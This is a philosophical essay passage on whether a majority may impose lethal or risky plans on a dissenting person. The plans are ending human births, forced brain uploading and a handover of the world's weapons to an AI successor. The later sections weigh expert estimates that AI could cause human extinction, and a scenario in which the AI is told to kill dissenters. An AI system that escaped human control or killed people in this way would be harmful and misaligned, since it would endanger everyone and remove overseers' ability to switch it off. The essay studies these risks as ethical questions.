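Even if everybody agreed to end births, the plan could still kill people in its final years. Eighty years after the last birth, for example, everyone alive would be at least 80.

| Year | Age of the youngest person | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Newborn | Births stop |
| 18 | 18 | The schools have no pupils |
| 45 | 45 | Very few women can still conceive, so it is nearly too late to start again without stored eggs or embryos |
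| 67 | 67 | Everyone has reached a common retirement age |
| 80 | 80 | Every human nurse, farmer and electrician is at least 80 |
| About 115 | About 115 | The last person has probably died |

The 100 people in the example are all adults already, so they would reach each stage about 20 years earlier. In a country with good medical care, more than half of the people born in year 0 might still be alive in year 80. They would need more care than any earlier population, and there would be no younger people to provide it.

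Interruptions in care can kill old people quickly. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, dozens of patients from a hospital and nursing home near the plant died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation. They had spent hours on buses, or days with hardly any staff, and radiation did not cause their deaths.

The 80 may stop having children, but they may not hand everything to the successors and leave the last people to fend for themselves. A reasonable standard would be that nobody's risk of dying rises because of the plan. A 90-year-old in year 90 should be no more likely to die that year than a 90-year-old was in year 0. To meet it, the plan would have to guarantee food, clean water, heating, medicines and nursing, as well as spare parts and repairs for the machines that supply them, until the last person dies.

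People would need to find out well before year 45 whether the machines can run a hospital without human help. If the machines cannot, people would then still be young enough to take over the wards and have children. Waiting until year 70 for the first test would risk the lives of everyone left.

People would also need control over what keeps them alive. In France, someone can sell a home *en viager*, which means the buyer makes regular payments until the seller dies and then gets the house. In 1965 the lawyer André-François Raffray made such an agreement with Jeanne Calment, who was 90. He paid until he died 30 years later, and his family then paid until she died at 122. The successors could receive the Earth on similar terms, with a duty to support every remaining human for life.

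Under this arrangement, the buyer profits if the seller dies soon. So the last generation should keep its own farms and power stations, while the rest of the land could pass to the successors earlier. Nobody should press old people to die so that the transition can finish. Even if assisted dying laws had good safeguards, a 95-year-old might feel great pressure if she knew a civilisation was waiting for her house.

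If the care failed, whether the resulting deaths counted as killing under these tests would depend on the cause. Deaths from an earthquake that nobody could have prepared for would be a misfortune. If the successors were persons capable of keeping promises, and they cut off a nursing home's electricity to keep it for themselves, they would have killed the residents. The plan's designers would share the responsibility if they could have foreseen this and had left the residents unprotected.

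### Uploading and survival

Nobody can upload a mind yet, but in *The Singularity* (2010) the philosopher David Chalmers describes several ways it might work. In destructive uploading, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, record its neurons and their connections, and load a working model into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to a living person's neurons, model each neuron's behavior and take over its function. After months or years, none of the original brain is left. Other methods might copy a brain without damaging it.

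Plan 5 is compulsory destructive uploading. The 80 plainly cause the destruction of Anna's brain, and they know that the scan will destroy it. Her brain also belongs to her as clearly as anything does. The remaining dispute is whether she dies.

Some philosophers hold that Anna is a living animal. On this biological view, the scan kills her even if the program is conscious and remembers her childhood. On the psychological view, a person continues if her memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way, so Anna might survive as a program. Locke, whose theory of rights strongly supports Anna, would not clearly support her here, because he thought that if a prince's consciousness entered a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince. On the further-fact view, survival depends on something beyond both body and psychology, such as a soul, which the scan might not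 copy.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records and destroys all the cells of his body on Earth, then builds an exact replica on Mars. A newer machine leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so for a few days he can talk to the replica who will outlive him. Parfit came to think that the question "Will it be me?" has no deep answer, and that people need not mind this. He thought that psychological continuity is what matters, and that being destroyed and replicated was about as good as ordinary survival.

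The 80 could conclude from Parfit's argument that plan 5 takes nothing important from Anna. But Parfit wanted to change how people think about their own futures. Someone he has convinced may step into the scanner calmly, but that does not justify pushing in someone he hasn't convinced. The argument also requires that the program has a mind. If it only imitates Anna's behaviour, her experience does not continue in it.

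Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive destructive uploading and another that they would. For the first, suppose a machine copies Dave's brain without harming it. The original Dave is still in his chair, so the program in the computer seems to be somebody else. Killing the original could hardly turn the program into him, so Dave would not survive destructive uploading. For the second, suppose devices replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, so he apparently survives all 100. He would presumably also survive if the devices worked faster, and at the limit the process looks much like destructive uploading. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading and is much less sure about the destructive kind.

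The argument for survival has a familiar weakness, which is that small changes can add up. A man whose hairs are all pulled out one at a time ends up bald, even though losing a single hair never makes anyone bald. Similarly, Dave might gradually cease to exist over 100 months without dying in any particular month.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, Chalmers and David Bourget asked academic philosophers whether a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain. Twenty-seven per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death, while the rest gave other answers, such as that the question is unclear. Respondents were more evenly divided about a teletransporter like Parfit's, which rebuilds the person from new matter, with 35 per cent choosing survival and 40 per cent death. Yet 44 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and only 19 per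 cent a biological one. Some respondents probably thought that a person could survive in new matter but doubted that a computer could be conscious.

### Whether a majority may decide that uploading is survival

If philosophers voted, the 80 would lose by two to one. This shows that Anna's view isn't eccentric, though it doesn't prove that she is right.

A community might need a common answer to some questions about uploading. If Ben, one of the 80, volunteers, somebody has to decide whether the program still owns his house and whether the technician is guilty of homicide. A vote could settle these matters for people who choose the procedure. The community doesn't need a common answer on whether Anna should go into the scanner, because the 80 can upload themselves while she stays as she is. New Jersey's brain death law already lets people with different beliefs live under different definitions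 of death.

The 80 might object that Anna's view is mistaken, and that the right to life cannot depend on what each person believes about death. They have a point. A man's belief that general anaesthesia ends one person and begins another would not make anaesthetists killers. But a surgeon should still not anaesthetise him against his will. If he needed an operation, she should explain the risks and accept his refusal.

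Courts have protected refusals that most people think mistaken. In 1979 a doctor in Ontario gave blood to an unconscious car-crash victim, Georgette Malette, although she was carrying a card that said she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. The blood may well have saved her life, but a court awarded her $20,000 for battery, and an appeal court upheld the award in 1990. So even if the 80 are right, and Anna wakes up in the computer happier than ever, they will have wronged her by operating without her consent.

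The Covenant supports this conclusion without settling whether an uploaded person survives. Article 7, which protects Anna from forced sterilisation, also forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without "free consent". The first compulsory uploads would certainly be experiments, and it is hard to see how later ones could stop being experiments, because no result would show whether the patients had survived. A program with Anna's memories would remember lying down in the scanner and claim to be Anna, whether she had survived or had died and left a very good copy.

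The 80 could try gradual uploading instead, since Chalmers has more confidence in it. That might reduce the chance that the procedure kills her, but replacing her neurons one by one against her will would still be an assault, repeated billions of times. Gradual uploading has a real advantage only for a volunteer, who can stop after a month if something seems wrong, unlike someone the 80 have forced to begin.

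One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. If Anna would have survived uploading and the 80 leave her alone, she misses something good, but she can still change her mind as long as they leave her a working scanner. If she would not have survived and they force her to upload, she dies, even though the program with her name will report that everything went well.

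## Plans that only risk killing people

Forced uploading would kill Anna only if she is right about what survival requires. Under plan 6, the handover to AI, she and the 80 agree about what counts as death but disagree about whether to risk it.

Anna's right to life must forbid some risks of death and allow others, and it is hard to say which. If it forbade every risk, nobody could drive past her house, because any driver might lose control and hit her. If it forbade only acts that are certain to kill, the 80 could play Russian roulette with her as often as they liked, as long as one chamber of the revolver was empty.

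### Nozick's missing line

Nozick's side constraints forbid killing Anna for the good of others, but he admits that risk is a serious problem for natural rights. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers the idea that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to her reaches a fixed value. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so a small chance of death might count as much as the certain loss of a finger.

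It is hard to decide where to set the value. People who believe in natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the fixed value is as low as the loss of a penny, almost any risk of death exceeds it, and nobody would be allowed to drive. If the value is higher, stealing a penny doesn't violate anyone's rights. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled solution.

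Nozick also considered letting people take risks with others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. That might work when a man's old tree could fall on his neighbour's shed. But nobody can compensate Anna once she is dead, and if plan 6 went wrong, there would be nobody left to compensate. He pointed out that such a system also leaves some fear uncompensated, because people who know they may become victims are afraid, and those who escape harm get nothing for that fear.

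Banning a risky activity also burdens the people it stops. An epileptic who may not drive loses something that most people rely on, and Nozick thought that those made safer by the ban must compensate the epileptic. He did not think compensation was owed to someone stopped from playing Russian roulette on unwilling people. Giving an AI the world's weapons is not an ordinary part of anyone's life, so on this principle Anna would owe the 80 nothing for stopping them.

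### Each person's prospects, or the losses of those who die

Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, disagree about when to judge a person's complaint. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an "ex ante" view, which judges complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them, and the government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second, but it gives every child better prospects than the first, so Frick thinks the government may choose it. On the opposing "ex post" view, the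 government should choose the first, because the children who would die under the second have the strongest complaint, as they lose far more than a child with a paralysed leg.

Both views have awkward results. In a large country, somebody will almost certainly die on the roads this year, and that person's loss is greater than anyone's inconvenience of walking, so a simple ex post view seems to forbid driving. On the ex ante view, the right choice can depend on whether anyone knows who will be harmed. If doctors learned the names of the 1,000 children whom the second vaccine would fail, Frick would choose the first, although the number of deaths would be the same. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that Frick's case for putting identified lives ahead of unidentified ones is unsound, and recommends an amended ex post view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would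 count both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they face.

This dispute matters less for plan 6 than for vaccines. Each vaccinated child has a one in 1,000 chance of dying, but some child is almost certain to die. Under plan 6, either everyone lives or everyone dies, so if Anna's chance of death is 1 per cent, the chance that anybody dies is also 1 per cent. An ex post contractualist who discounts losses by their probability therefore arrives at the same figure as Frick. Both must then ask what Anna gets in return. The children get protection from a virus that would otherwise kill them, while the main beneficiaries of plan 6 are the successors.

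Frick also requires people carrying out a plan with several steps to be able to justify each step to everyone affected when they take it. Suppose a town could raise everyone's life expectancy by drawing lots each year and killing the loser for organs. The lottery fails Frick's requirement because somebody would eventually have to kill a particular person who was begging to live. The requirement would also rule out a version of plan 6 in which the 80 instruct the AI to kill the dissenters if land ever runs short, however unlikely a shortage is. It would not by itself rule out a handover in which the only danger is that the AI malfunctions.

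### Threats that have not yet killed anyone

Anna can invoke the Covenant before the AI attacks. In paragraph 7 of General Comment No. 36, the UN Human Rights Committee says that a state may violate Article 6 through a foreseeable threat to life even if nobody dies. In 1997, for example, Zambian police shot and wounded Rodger Chongwe, an opposition politician. He survived, but the Committee still found a violation of his right to life.

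Paragraph 22 also requires states to control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. An American vote to let a Californian company risk human extinction would therefore not determine what the United States owed people in Kenya.

The European Court of Human Rights set a more precise test for when a state must act in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher in London had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and later shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The court held that a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. The family lost on this point because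 the court found that the police had not had enough evidence of such a risk.

A risk can be real without being likely. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered the suicide of Melanie Rabone, whom a psychiatric hospital had let go home for two days. An expert put the risk at 5 per cent on the first day and higher after that. The court held that this risk was real and also "immediate", which it took to mean present and continuing rather than about to happen within minutes. A hospital has a special responsibility for its patients, but a government that planned to hand its weapons to an AI would have at least as much responsibility for its citizens.

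The *Osman* test concerns identified people, whereas plan 6 threatens everybody, but the European Court has applied a similar duty to dangers that threaten the public. In 1993, two years after experts had warned of the danger, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held Turkey responsible. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, it held that scientific uncertainty about the exact health effects did not excuse the state from protecting people.

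All these judgments concern states that failed to stop a danger. If the 80 govern, they create the danger themselves, so it would be strange to hold them to a lower legal standard.

### Eighty million expected deaths

A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. In practice either everyone would die or nobody would, but the expected figure is still useful for comparing this risk with others that governments allow.

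Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks from industry, published its limits on the risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who bear it in the wider interest of society, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, whoever runs the activity must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

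People have had to consider how much risk of extinction to accept before. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed one of them, Arthur Compton, in 1959, reported that he had decided to stop the work if the chance was more than about three in a million. Other physicists said that their calculations had ruled ignition out.

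| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Time at the British limit that gives one person the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 24,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | about 1,050 years |
| 1 in 4 | 2 billion | about 2,900 years |

The British limit is a regulator's judgement, not the boundary of the right to life, and a later government could change it. But officials set it for activities that society wants, such as generating electricity, and they already allowed for the fact that some neighbours of a power station never agreed to live near one. Even the most optimistic version of plan 6, with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, would impose as much risk in a single decision as the limit allows in ten years.

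### What AI researchers estimate

The largest current set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

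*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer to the general question was 5 per cent, half the figure in the later survey.

Multiplying these percentages by 8 billion would not reliably estimate the expected deaths. A permanent loss of power might leave everyone alive, so the chance of mass death could be much lower. Only about a tenth of the people invited to the newer survey replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies. Grace and her co-authors also warned in 2024 that AI experts are not necessarily good at forecasting AI.

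Some insiders have given higher figures for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes it within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50 per cent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates or slows development. Irving was speaking in a series of interviews whose makers concede that they did not choose a representative group, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*.

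Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions one, by the Forecasting Research Institute, that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, the median for specialists in 2022. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent.

Whether the risk to Anna exceeds the British limit depends on whose estimate is right. Hubinger's figure implies a yearly risk of more than 1 per cent, over 100 times the limit. Spread evenly until 2100, the specialists' 3 per cent is about four times the limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about half of it. If the superforecasters are right, ordinary AI development might be no riskier than some activities that governments already tolerate, though developers would still have to reduce the risk as far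 as they reasonably could. Plan 6 would presumably be riskier than ordinary development, because the 80 would give up control deliberately.

The people who want to run the risk should have to show that it is small. The 80 might object that estimates of it are too uncertain to justify restricting anybody. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, agrees that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but thinks 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But regulators would not let an airline fly passengers in a new aircraft if it could not say whether the chance of a crash was 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

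### The people who die while others wait

The strongest reply to Anna is that stopping AI could also lead to deaths, including hers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could find treatments for both.

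His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. A launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

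At 170,000 deaths a day, it takes about 16 months for as many people to die as the 80 million expected deaths. Suppose that superintelligence would end all of these daily deaths, and that delaying it by 16 months would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The delay would then lead to about as many deaths as it could be expected to prevent.

Bostrom's more detailed models include progress in safety, and some recommend waiting for years before a launch. People with 40 years left have roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any one year. So, ignoring smaller effects, waiting makes sense in his model as long as each year lowers the risk from launching by more than about 2.5 percentage points. He often favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

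The result depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the 97 per cent limit in the simple calculation falls to about 44 per cent, which is still far above most estimates of the risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a final judgement about timing would need to include other important factors. His paper deliberately leaves out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this and feared that AI might kill him before he was 65.

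Even if Bostrom is right about superintelligence, his argument gives little support to replacement. His patients accept the operation because they hope to live for centuries. Under Plan 6, the 100 people would get only a comfortable old age, after which only the successors would remain. Since they would gain no extra years, the AI would have to make the rest of their lives better to justify the risk. By Bostrom's formula, if life after the handover were a tenth better but no longer, a person would gain on average only if the risk of immediate death were below about 9 per cent. The 80 could also offer Anna rejuvenation, but then they would be proposing that humans stay.

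### Whether Anna's expected gain can replace her consent

Suppose the 80 make that offer and Bostrom's calculation is correct for Anna. She can expect to live far longer if they launch than if they don't, but she still says no.

In Bostrom's comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, just as Georgette Malette was entitled to refuse her blood transfusion. If the 80 argue that Anna would have agreed if she had thought clearly, they are relying on a hypothetical contract, which Dworkin wrote is "no contract at all". Doctors do rely on what an unconscious patient would probably want, because they cannot ask her, but Anna is awake and the 80 have asked her.

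However, a surgeon can leave one patient alone and operate on the next, whereas nobody can launch a superintelligence only for volunteers. Suppose Ben is dying of cancer. If Anna's refusal is enough to stop the launch, he loses his best hope of a cure. Her refusal may then seem to impose death on him, just as his launch would impose a risk of death on her.

The two are not equivalent, because Anna did not give Ben cancer, and his right to life does not entitle him to a treatment that might kill her. He may take an experimental drug himself, but he may not add it to the town's water supply, even if it has a good chance of helping everyone who drinks it. He can ask the others to spend far more on cancer research, and they may have a duty to agree.

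Expected gain can help justify a risk when the risk is small and people share it. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, so none of them can complain merely because the others drive. A pilot, by contrast, exposes people on the ground to a risk they don't impose on the pilot. Someone who hates cars still benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and a town may reasonably allow traffic without her consent. If the town needed everyone's consent for every tiny risk, one resident could stop all the others from cooking with gas.

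That argument becomes weaker as the risk grows. A town that let drivers kill one resident in ten could not justify it by saying that the survivors were much better off. Anna also exposes the 80 to far less danger than plan 6 would expose her to, and the gain they promise her depends on their estimates of the risk and on the assumption that she wants what they want. She might think the chance of death is ten times higher, or prefer 40 years she can count on to a chance at 1,400. Her expected gain can be a good reason for the 80 to keep trying to persuade her, and perhaps to accept a very small risk that nobody can confine to volunteers, but it does not give them her permission to impose a large one.

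### What strong public support could justify

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, were among the first to sign.

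The statement joins its two conditions with "and", so lifting the ban would require both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. If 80 per cent of the public wanted a superintelligence that most scientists expected to kill people, the ban would stay. The statement does not define "strong" support or specify whether the public includes people in countries that have no AI companies. It also does not require unanimity, so Anna might still have to live with a superintelligence she had voted against, though one that scientists broadly considered safe.

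For now, the public seems far from approving. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov survey from that same month in which 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The survey does not show that they were right, but an AI company would find it hard to claim that people had knowingly accepted a risk on their own behalf when most of them expected disaster.

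A majority has a legitimate say about moderate risks. In 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, and it never opened. If a few more people had voted yes, its opponents would have had to live near a reactor they considered dangerous, but this would not obviously have violated their right to life. Citizens needed a single decision about the power station, reasonable people disagreed about its safety, and a regulator would have had to keep the risk low.

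Plan 6 lacks most of these features. The 80 could postpone the handover, keep human control over the weapons, or test the AI for longer with a reliable way to switch it off. A vote may help to choose between those precautions. It may also impose a ban on superintelligence, since a ban would frustrate some people's hopes without killing them. But the number of votes doesn't affect how safe the AI is, so if the handover has a one in ten chance of killing Anna, winning the vote doesn't reduce that chance.
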